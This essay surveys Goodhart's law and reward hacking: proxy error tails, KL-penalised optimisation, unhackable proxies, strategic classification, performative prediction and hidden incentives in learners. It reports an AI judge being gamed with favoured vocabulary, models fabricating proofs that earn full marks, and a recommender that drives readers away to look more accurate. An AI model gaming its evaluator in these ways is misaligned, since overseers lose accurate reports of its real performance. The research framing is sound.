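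Wahi also tested a restricted optimiser, a stand-in for prompt editing, that could shift probability only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. The restriction worked well under proxy A, where the true reward ended at 0.60, but under proxy B the true reward ended at 0.04. Limiting how far an optimiser can move helps little when the proxy is wrong about the output it starts from.

Those numbers are invented, but Wahi also reports a case from a production system in which one AI model judged another's explanations. A revised prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary the judge already favoured. The system's precision at finding defects, which was its job, didn't change.

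A large error can also be harmless. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, every score is wrong but the ranking is correct, so best-of-n picks the same answer as it would with the true reward. A KL-penalised policy doesn't change either, because the constant cancels out of its probabilities. Both results hold however strongly the proxy is optimised, even if the constant is a million. The proxy that overrated the freak answers, by contrast, was ruinous despite its tiny average error.

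*Take Goodhart Seriously* makes a sweeping form of the argument. It reasons that no trained system ever fully satisfies its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and training stops early, and that no written objective captures what its developer meant. Some discrepancy is therefore certain. The paper adds that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, and calls for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. A discrepancy doesn't always cause harm, as the constant offset shows, but the paper argues that the harmless cases depend on narrow conditions that real proxies are unlikely to meet.

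### Heavy and light tails

One such condition is that the error has a light tail. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) suggest that when errors follow a power law, and so have a heavy tail, selection can be counter-productive if it keeps a smaller top-scoring share than $\sqrt{ρ^{-2}-1}$, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.9 the limit is about the top half, and at 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 keeps proxy and goal positively related down to roughly the top one in 50 billion.

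The rule is rough even for power laws. In one simulation, both the goal and the error had power-law tails, but the goal's was thinner, and harm began only when the selector kept about one candidate in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy gets better as selection tightens.

Does a KL penalty protect against heavy-tailed error? Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it may not. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Their construction takes the outputs with errors above some high cut-off and makes them slightly more common, leaving the relative frequencies of all other outputs alone. Take an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1:

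| Cut-off for the error | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |
| 100,000,000 | $10^{-24}$ | 0.001% | about 1,500 | 0.0004 |

A higher cut-off makes the boosted outputs rarer, which raises the logarithm in the KL divergence. But each one also brings more reward, so the policy needs fewer of them, and this lowers the KL divergence by more than the logarithm raises it. A high enough cut-off therefore allows arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. In the last row, 99,999 outputs in 100,000 still come from the base policy, so the average true value hardly changes. If the errors were instead normal with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by m would require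 at least m²/2 nats. A gain of 15 would require 112 nats, and 0.0004 nats would allow a gain of only 0.03.

If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then true value grows without bound as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues find the same difference between light and heavy tails when the optimiser discards everything below a threshold, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails.

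"Catastrophic" here means only that the optimised policy ends up no better than the base policy. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training would more likely raise reward and KL divergence together, so the policy could still improve. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed value. Once the proxy reward is high, the most efficient way to raise it further may be to make the rare hacks more extreme and let the quality of everything else decline. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid huge losses.

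To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama was very unlikely to write it. Training Llama to produce it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model. With heavy-tailed errors, a much larger gain would have been possible for the same divergence.

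This is decent evidence about two small models that are now old, but it concerns the scores rather than the errors. It also doesn't explain why earlier experiments found that true quality fell under optimisation, which light-tailed, independent errors can't cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent of quality. Independence does seem the weakest assumption in this literature, since a persuasive wrong answer gets its high score because of how it is wrong.

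*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) drops the assumption by giving correct and incorrect answers separate score distributions. Suppose the two kinds of answer are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. Correct answers are the majority among scores above 1, but the two are equally common among scores above 2, and incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by about 4,700 to one among scores above 6. This happens even though neither distribution has a heavy tail and the proxy is right on average. The paper derives a test for this danger that uses only the reward scores, which partly undercuts the claim that nobody can predict the breaking point, though the test relies on the scores separating right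 answers from wrong ones.

Making a proxy more accurate can even make it worse. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. If independent normal errors have a standard deviation of 2, the true value of the selected answers keeps growing as the bar rises. Now remove the error from every answer whose true value is more than one unit from the average. A very high score then almost always comes from a mediocre answer with a big error, and the average true value can't get past 1. (They give the limit as 0. The selected answers in fact crowd against the top of the mediocre band, which makes it 1, but either way the growth has gone.)

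### Unhackable proxies and lost information

A designer might accept a proxy that leaves things out if it never rewards a change for the worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. One that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

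That proxy also fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic 60% of the time and nothing else earns 0.6 on both measures. Cleaning the attic half the time and the kitchen always earns 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Over all randomised policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or rate them all equally, setting aside cases where the true reward itself rates them all equally.

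The proof is easiest to follow if the system may toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. Two unhackable rewards that each distinguish some policies share a best policy and a worst one. For any third policy, one mixture of the best and worst policies matches its proxy value and one matches its true value. If these mixtures differ, a mixture between them scores higher than the third policy on one reward and lower on the other, which can't happen if the rewards are unhackable. So the two mixtures are always the same, and both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

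The theorem applies to any set of policies with nonzero volume. That includes all policies within a small KL divergence of a base policy that gives every action some probability. Tightening a KL penalty therefore limits the damage but never makes an imperfect proxy unhackable. If the set of policies is finite, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if any policy does badly on the proxy and well on the true objective, even though, as they remark, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Hackability is also "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem shows that nearly any proxy has these errors, but not whether an optimiser will reach them or how much harm they would do.

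In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain where the errors come from. What people want from an answer depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and an evaluator reduces them to one score. Very different answers can then score the same, as when a flawed marker gives full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated one. Optimisation amplifies the errors caused by this loss of information. When developers repair the evaluator, the model and the evaluator adapt to each other and often end up with the same blind spots.

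A proxy that gives good and bad outputs equal scores can do harm even if the optimiser never searches for strange outputs. Suppose that on a hard problem, a model gives a valid proof 2% of the time and a fabricated one 18% of the time, and otherwise admits it can't solve the problem. If both kinds of proof get full marks and the admission gets none, strong optimisation removes the admissions but doesn't change the ratio of valid to fabricated proofs, so the model ends up fabricating a proof 90% of the time.

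However, the hypothesis overlaps with its rival, the view that optimisation leaves the data. Wang and colleagues say that strong optimisation pushes models into regions that the evaluator's training data barely represented, which is the rival view. Wahi, who builds on the hypothesis, adds that compression alone proves nothing, because a single number can rank answers perfectly well for a given task. It is also hard to think of a hack that would count against the hypothesis, since any hack shows that the score left something out.

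### Distance, coverage and a loose use of "shift"

If the proxy's errors are already in place, how much it overrates the result of optimisation depends on the direction the optimiser moves the distribution as well as the distance. Wahi's counterexample has three equally likely outputs, all truly worth 0, and a proxy that wrongly gives the second a score of 1. One optimiser can move the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL divergence of 0.28 nats. Another can reach only 1/3, 0.4 and 4/15, a divergence of 0.013 nats. The first moves about twenty times as far, but away from the error, so the proxy overrates it by 0.15, compared with 0.4 for the second. Methods therefore can't be ranked by vulnerability using only the maximum distance each can move.

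Distance still limits how much the average overestimate can grow. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, a policy at divergence d can increase it by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. For the short move above, the limit is 0.08 and the actual increase is 0.07. The limit requires a finite M, so it doesn't apply to the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues describe.

Calling all these cases distribution shift makes the term too broad to distinguish one cause of failure from another. Any system that behaved well in training and badly afterwards has produced something that training lacked, so the term would cover every failure absent from training. The world also shifts constantly, and most of its shifts do no harm.

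Coverage helps define the term. The smaller the factor by which optimisation multiplies the probability of any output, the larger the share of the eventual error that must already be present in ordinary answers. In the best-of-16 example, if each exploit carries an error of one point, the average error rises from 0.1 before selection to about 0.8 after it. A designer who compared the proxy with careful human judgement on 1,000 ordinary answers would have found the exploits at once but very probably missed the freak answers. We can attribute a failure to the proxy if such a check would have caught it, and otherwise to the shift. Guarantees for best-of-n sampling can rest on the same distinction. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method that is provably optimal if the reward model is close to the true reward, on average, over the base model's samples. The exploit example breaks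 that condition before any optimisation.

Some cases fall in between. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) simulates a system that filters answers for safety and then picks the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. One answer in 100 is unsafe but passes the filter, and the learned reward for such answers has a heavier upper tail. As the number of samples rises from one to 8,192, the unsafe share of accepted picks rises from 2.3% to nearly all, and the average true reward drops from 0.79 to 0.20. A thousand ordinary samples would include about ten of these unsafe answers, but would mostly miss the extreme scores that decide the outcome. Choosing at random among the answers that pass the filter avoids the problem. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead chooses at random with better odds for higher scores, which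 reduces the effect in its own toy model.

Checking ordinary answers also requires a judge who can tell an exploit from a good answer. If the people who label the data prefer confident answers to correct ones, the proxy learns the same preference from their labels. More labels from the same people would only make it learn that preference more precisely, so the proxy would still be wrong even if the labels covered every kind of answer.

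## The view that people and markets respond to the rule

A designer can cover every kind of case, label each one correctly and still end up with a rule that fails, because people and firms may behave differently once the rule is in force. Borrowers, drivers and stock traders, unlike proteins, can find out about a rule and react to it, and their reactions change the data-generating process.

### The Lucas critique

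In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of statistical models to compare government policies. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so a relationship estimated under one policy reflects the expectations people had under it. A new policy changes those expectations, and the relationship can change too. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites this argument, alongside Goodhart's law, as a forerunner of its own subject, how people change their behaviour to suit an algorithm.

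Inflation and unemployment are the textbook example. In a simplified economy, unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expected, and half a percentage point lower for each point that inflation exceeds expectations. For years inflation has varied around 2%, and everyone has expected 2%. An economist who studies the records finds that unemployment equals 6 minus half the inflation rate, and calculates that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%. When the government raises inflation to 6%, unemployment falls at first, but it returns to 5% as people come to expect the higher inflation.

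The economist's equation correctly described the past. The records might include a few years of 6% inflation and 3% unemployment, so the policy needn't have gone outside the range of the data, but there was no year in which people *expected* 6%. An economist who had recorded expectations as well as inflation could have found a relationship that still held after the policy changed. One who only refits the old equation to the new data gets 8 minus half the inflation rate, which again seems to show that a little more inflation would lower unemployment.

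### Strategic classification

In computer science, *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models one person facing one rule as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant knows the rule and can change their own features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Jury wants its decisions to be right for Contestant's original features. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant changes their features only if they can get accepted at a cost of less than 2.

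"Strategic Classification" opens with the example of the number of books in a family's home, which predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used it for admissions, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Keeping the rule secret is an unreliable defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

The lender from the earlier example can respond to gaming by raising its cut-off. Say that a loan is worth £45 to each applicant and that each sham payment costs £10 in fees and trouble, so applicants will fake up to four payments. The 200 who faked their way to a count of ten had between six and nine real payments, 50 of them at each number. If the lender raises the cut-off to 14, an applicant with nine real payments needs five more, which would cost £50, and doesn't try. Everyone with ten or more real payments can still reach 14.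 The lender therefore funds the same 500 people as it did before anyone knew the rule, and 90% of them repay.

Honest applicants near the cut-off bear the cost. If 50 have ten real payments, 50 have 11, 50 have 12 and 50 have 13, they spend £40, £30, £20 and £10 each, or £5,000 in total, on sham payments that they didn't need under the old cut-off. The lender's accounts don't include this spending, so the new rule looks like a complete success there. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, credit a 2019 paper by Milli and colleagues with showing that strategic classification leaves the people classified worse off when the features have no causal effect on the outcome.

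Raising the threshold works this well only because every applicant faces the same costs. If half the applicants at each count had to pay £20 for each sham payment, because they have fewer bills to split, they would fake at most two.

| Cut-off | Weaker applicants who get a loan | Stronger applicants turned away |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 0 |
| 12 | 50 | 0 |
| 13 | 25 | 25 |
| 14 | 0 | 50 |

No cut-off now separates the two groups. At a cut-off of 14, the lender funds some people with ten or 11 real payments and turns away 50 others with the same record because they are worse at faking. The final count depends on both creditworthiness and skill at gaming, and the lender can't tell how much is due to each. Björkegren and colleagues take this point from work by Frankel and Kartik, who call the effect muddling.

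Hardt and colleagues found that the difficulty of designing a good rule depends on the structure of these costs. In the simplest case, such as buying books, each set of features has a cost, and moving from one set to another costs the difference, or nothing if the new set costs less. An efficient algorithm can then get arbitrarily close to the best accuracy possible against people who respond. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier when spammers did even a small amount of gaming, including when the assumed costs were substantially wrong. However, the gaming was simulated, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have reacted.

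### Gaming and real improvement

Some responses are good for everyone. If the lender asked for a month's instalments in savings, the same 200 applicants might save that much, and having the savings might raise their chance of repaying from 60% to 90%. The lender would then make 700 loans and 630 borrowers would repay, which is still 90%. Across all 1,000 applicants, the number able to repay would rise from 750 to 810. P(x) would shift as far as it did when people split their phone bills, but P(y|x) would stay the same, so the prediction would still hold.

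Góis and colleagues connect this difference to causation. In their loan example, income affects whether people repay, while education may predict repayment only because both depend on social background. Applicants who respond to a rule based on income may become better borrowers, but a rule that rewards education encourages people to spend effort on something that doesn't help them repay. Góis and colleagues prove that a rule using only causal features can make no errors once people have adapted. The rule sets a high threshold, and applicants who would have fallen short improve until they are certain to repay.

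That proof relies on the strong assumptions that unobserved factors affect the outcome only within a limited range of the causal features, and that everyone in that range can move above it. Many loan applicants, for example, can't readily raise their income. Góis and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data. A rule that uses only causal features also loses any predictive information in the other features.

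Björkegren and colleagues point out that even pure gaming can improve predictions if the people who find it easy are also the ones the decision-maker is looking for. For example, if only well-organised applicants managed to split their bills, and well-organised people repay their loans, many tiny payments would suggest that an applicant will repay.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

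A prediction can change the outcome it predicts even when nobody is trying to beat the rule. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two medical examples. A prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital may lead staff to arrange follow-up care that prevents the return. A prediction that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies.

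Economists had worried about this long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the concern to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described, and that such forecasting was therefore impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds continuously to it. Let ŷ be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share and R(ŷ) the share that results. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, so R(ŷ) must equal ŷ for some forecast from 0 to 1. If the candidate gets 40% plus 0.3 points for every point in the forecast, a forecast of 57% comes true.

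Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea to machine learning. Their distribution map D(θ) gives the data distribution that follows when a model with parameters θ is deployed. If ℓ(Z;θ) is the model's loss on a data point Z, its performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$.

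A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it brings about:

$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$.

Retraining a stable model on fresh data returns the same model. Unlike a stable model, the optimal model is chosen by accounting for how the data would change if a different model were deployed.

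### Why retraining can settle on a bad model

The two can be far apart. Consider an agency that publishes a price forecast θ. Traders react to it, so that prices have a mean of 10 + 0.5θ and a variance of 1 + 0.25θ². A high forecast pushes prices up and also makes them more volatile. The agency measures its loss by the squared error, whose average is the variance plus the square of the gap between the mean and the forecast:

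$PR(\theta) = 1 + 0.25\theta^2 + (10 - 0.5\theta)^2 = 101 - 10\theta + 0.5\theta^2$.

For any fixed set of prices, the forecast with the lowest squared error is the mean. An agency that retrains on the latest data will therefore replace θ with 10 + 0.5θ each time. Starting from a forecast of 0, this happens:

| Forecast θ | Mean price | Variance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 101 |
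| 10 | 15 | 26 | 51 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 57.25 | 63.5 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 77.56 | 79.1 |
| 20 (the limit) | 20 | 101 | 101 |

Retraining reaches the optimal forecast, 10, at the first step, then moves away from it because a forecast of 10 is too low by 5 on average and the agency corrects the error. By the time the forecasts are right on average, at θ = 20, prices are so volatile that the risk is 101, double the risk at the optimum and no better than when the agency forecast 0.

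Data collected at θ = 20 won't reveal the mistake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why by splitting the performative risk of a new model θ in two, where φ is the model now in use:

$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi)) + [\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))]$.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's loss into two terms. The first is its loss on current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The second is the change in loss that occurs when the data respond to the new model, and they use "steering" for reducing loss this way. When the agency forecasts 20, that forecast has a loss of 101 on the prices that follow, while a forecast of 10 has a loss of 201 on the same prices. If the agency published the forecast of 10 instead, prices would change and its loss would fall by 150 to 51. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers,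 because the data at a stable point never contradict the model.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, note that this makes an optimal model hard to verify as well as hard to find. A designer can check that a model is stable by deploying it, retraining and seeing whether the model changes. But to check that it is optimal, the designer must know how well every other model would do on the data its own deployment would produce.

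The best model can also be one whose forecasts are wrong on average. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, borrowers fall into two equal groups that would default 70% and 30% of the time if nobody made a forecast. Each point by which the forecast differs from 50% moves the true rate by 0.2 points in the same direction, perhaps through the interest rate. The stable forecast for the riskier group is 75%, and 75% of them default. The forecast that minimises average squared error is about 83%, but only about 77% then default. The exaggeration adds to the error, but it also makes defaults easier to predict in both groups, so the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183. The lender's forecasts improve by its own measure, but some riskier borrowers default who would otherwise have repaid.

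### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if people don't respond too strongly. The condition uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If two models differ by 1, their data distributions differ by at most ε in earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. The loss must curve upwards in θ at a rate of at least γ, and its gradient in θ must change by no more than β when either θ or a data point changes by 1. If

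$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$,

retraining converges to a single stable model, and the distance left after each round is at most εβ/γ times the distance before it.

The proof compares what happens after deploying two models, θ and φ. Retraining after φ gives the model G(φ), where the average gradient on φ's data is zero. The data that follow θ differ from φ's by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the average gradient at G(φ) on θ's data has size at most βε‖θ − φ‖. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, G(θ), the best model for θ's data, lies within βε‖θ − φ‖/γ of G(φ). If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining therefore brings the two models closer together, and retraining converges to the same model from every starting point.

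For the price forecasts, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be less than 1. If prices are normally distributed, ε is about 0.58. The theorem then guarantees that each round removes at least 42% of the remaining distance, and in fact each round removes half.

Convergence can fail without these conditions. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 0 if the forecast is at least a half and 1 otherwise, much as a road fills up when an app shows it as clear. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. The best forecast is always a half, even though the outcome is always 0 or 1.

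They also proved that stable and optimal models can't be too far apart:

$\|\theta_{PO} - \theta_{PS}\| \leq \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$,

where $L_z$ is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by 1. The bound is reassuring when people barely respond. It says nothing about the price forecasts, because the squared error has no finite $L_z$ when prices have no limit. Keeping prices and forecasts between 0 and 40 would make $L_z$ equal to 80, but the bound would then be about 47, which is wider than the whole range.

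A designer who knows how people will respond doesn't need to retrain in the field. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, show that if each prediction changes the chance of an outcome by a known linear formula, a designer can use data from before deployment to learn a model that works well afterwards. For example, suppose a road has an 80% chance of a jam and a warning halves that chance. A warning would be wrong 60% of the time and silence would be wrong 80% of the time, so issuing the warning leads to fewer errors. But Kirev and colleagues also prove that no method can learn from such data alone if the response could be anything.

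Another limitation of the basic framework is that D(θ) depends only on the model now in use. In practice, people remember earlier rules, share tricks and get better at gaming, so the same cut-off may have a different effect in its third year than in its first month.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues measured how much people change their behaviour in response to a rule by paying them to change it. Lenders in Kenya commonly use applicants' phone-use data to set credit limits, and borrowers have learned which habits raise the limit. Financial regulations prevented the team from making real loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid cash rewards. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi, who could run the app for about 16 weeks.

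In some weeks the app offered no reward, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others, it offered a randomly assigned reward for one habit, such as three Kenyan shillings for each text sent, up to 250 shillings. Each cent of reward for texting added about 25 texts a week, whereas a cent for calling more people during working hours added only about half a person. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and averages were easier to manipulate than more complicated measures, such as the variation in call length. People also differed, with those at the 90th percentile finding gaming 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th.

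The team used these measurements to build a "strategy-robust" rule. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit people's normal behaviour. But if each feature has weight β and its own manipulation cost C, people will shift it by β/C, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. The robust method chooses the weights that best fit the features *after* that shift, so it relies less on habits that are easy to fake.

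In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it classified as, for example, a high earner. Some participants also learned details of the rule. This disclosure reduced the predictive performance of standard rules by 23% on average, but that of the robust rules by only about 8%.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that people respond to a rule when it pays them to, and that it helps to measure in advance how hard it is for them to change their behaviour. The size of the effect elsewhere is less certain. Phone habits explained only about 2% of the variation in income or in intelligence test scores even before anyone had a reason to cheat, so the standard rules didn't have much accuracy to lose. The team also discussed with participants how to change their behaviour, to imitate what borrowers would work out over time, and the rewards were far smaller than a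 loan.

The same paper also reports simulations in which the team set how hard each habit was to fake so as to expose the weakness of standard methods. Ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 while people behaved normally and 3,961 once they responded to the rule. Retraining on all the data gathered so far cut the error to 626 in the next round, 8.4 in the one after and 1.96 after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule achieved 1.94 immediately. When the model was retrained on only the latest round, its weight on the habit that was easiest to fake kept alternating between high and low.

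### Stock-return predictors after publication

Financial markets offer a test on a larger scale, because researchers publish rules for predicting share prices and anyone can trade on them. A typical study ranks companies by some characteristic and shows that buying the shares at one end of the ranking and selling those at the other would have made money. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 such predictors beyond the years the original studies covered. Portfolio returns were 26% lower outside the original sample and 58% lower after publication, both relative to returns within that sample.

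The difference between these figures helps to separate selection from response. Researchers try many characteristics and publish the ones that work, so some of the published returns are luck, as the optimiser's curse implies. That luck disappears in new data whether or not anyone has read the study, whereas trading on the study mostly starts once it is public. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of selection, since some investors may have known about a result before it appeared in a journal. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to trading by investors who had learned of the predictor. McLean told Fortune (2012) that investors read the paper and trade on the strategy, which moves prices closer to what the shares are worth and leaves less profit to make.

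Other patterns fit this explanation. Returns fell further for the predictors that had looked most profitable, as they would if those attracted the most money. Returns stayed higher in portfolios of illiquid and unusually risky shares, which are expensive or dangerous to trade. Published predictors also became more correlated with one another, which would happen if the same investors were using several of them at once.

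The exact split is uncertain. In a draft with 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff (2013) estimated declines of about 10% out of sample, which they couldn't distinguish from zero, and 35% after publication. Trading would then account for about 25 points out of 35, compared with 32 out of 58 in the published version. Trading also became cheaper and faster over the same decades, which could have eroded these profits even if nobody had read the studies.

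Later international evidence makes it harder to attribute the decline in returns to publication alone. In *Anomalies Across the Globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2020) examined 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere can read the same journals, so if knowing about a predictor were enough to eliminate its returns, they should have fallen in other countries too. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading keep investors from exploiting the predictors abroad. That would fit strategic classification, in which people respond to a rule only when doing so leaves them better off. But a change specific to American markets and unrelated to publication could produce the same pattern. The results do weaken the idea that the original findings were mostly luck, because lucky findings from American data should have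 failed abroad.

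## The view that learners can profit from causing the shift

When traders act on a published stock-return predictor, the predictor becomes less accurate. But people's response to a model can make its task easier, and training that rewards accuracy may then favour models that provoke the response. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a news recommender whose developers score it on how well it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can score better by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

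Suppose half of a site's readers click on almost nothing but sport, so the recommender predicts 95% of their clicks. The other half click just as often but have varied tastes, and it predicts only 55% of their clicks. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If the recommender fills the front page with sport and four in five of the readers with varied tastes leave, the site loses 40% of its audience. The recommender's accuracy rises to 88%, although it predicts no reader's clicks any better than before.

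Krueger and colleagues regard this as a form of cheating. The developers wanted accurate predictions about their existing readers, but their score doesn't distinguish between the two ways of raising it. Which way a recommender uses can depend on the learning algorithm, even if the score stays the same.

### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score, and absent if it wouldn't. A present incentive is revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it wouldn't. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

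A recommender has an incentive to drive some readers away only if some are harder to predict than others. Even then, the incentive may stay hidden from a recommender that adjusts only to the accuracy of its latest predictions, because nothing in its training connects today's front page with next month's audience. If training does reveal the incentive, the recommender still may not pursue it, for example because it is too hard to work out which articles drive readers away. Developers routinely hide incentives. For example, they keep the test set out of training because a model could score better by memorising the answers.

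A learner's good behaviour doesn't prove that an incentive is hidden from it, since the learner may just lack the capacity or training to pursue that incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests" so simple that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### The supervised test

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, at every step. The target $y_2$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The target $y_1$ also has mean 0, but its variance depends on a state s that the learner can't see. The variance is σ² when s = 1 and zero when s = 0. At the next step, s is 0 if the learner's prediction of $y_2$, $\hat y_2$, is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

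The expected squared error at step t, added over both targets, is

$E[\ell_t] = (s_t\sigma^2 + \hat y_1^2) + (1 + \hat y_2^2)$.

Both targets average 0 whatever the learner does, so predicting 0 for both is always best for the present step. Raising $\hat y_2$ to just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the present loss and removes σ² from the next one. A learner that always predicts 0 has an average loss of 1 + σ², while one that keeps $\hat y_2$ just above 0.5 averages about 1.25. A far-sighted learner therefore gains from this less accurate prediction whenever σ² exceeds 0.25. In that case, predicting 0 for both targets is stable but not optimal, in the terms of performative prediction.

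Ordinary gradient descent passed the test. The slope of the present loss with respect to $\hat y_2$ is $2\hat y_2$, which pulls the prediction back towards 0. The calculation doesn't include the prediction's effect on the next step's state.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning, in which one learning process tunes another. It trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Noise in the targets keeps changing each learner's predictions, so $\hat y_2$ may drift above 0.5 for a few learners. Their next loss is usually lower when σ² is large, so population-based training copies them. When the population was large and T was small, the learners often failed the test, although each one still used gradient descent on its current loss.

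### A game against one's past self

Another test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays each round against its own previous move.

| | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. The learner is supposed to maximise only its present reward, so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperating represents giving something up now for a more favourable situation later.

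A standard reinforcement learning method that put no weight on future rewards learned to defect. Under population-based training, learners often cooperated if the population was large and the interval between selections was short, even when selection took place after every round. Selection this frequent can still favour cooperation because a learner that defects with probability p in every round has an average reward of −p/2. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to score better even on a single round.

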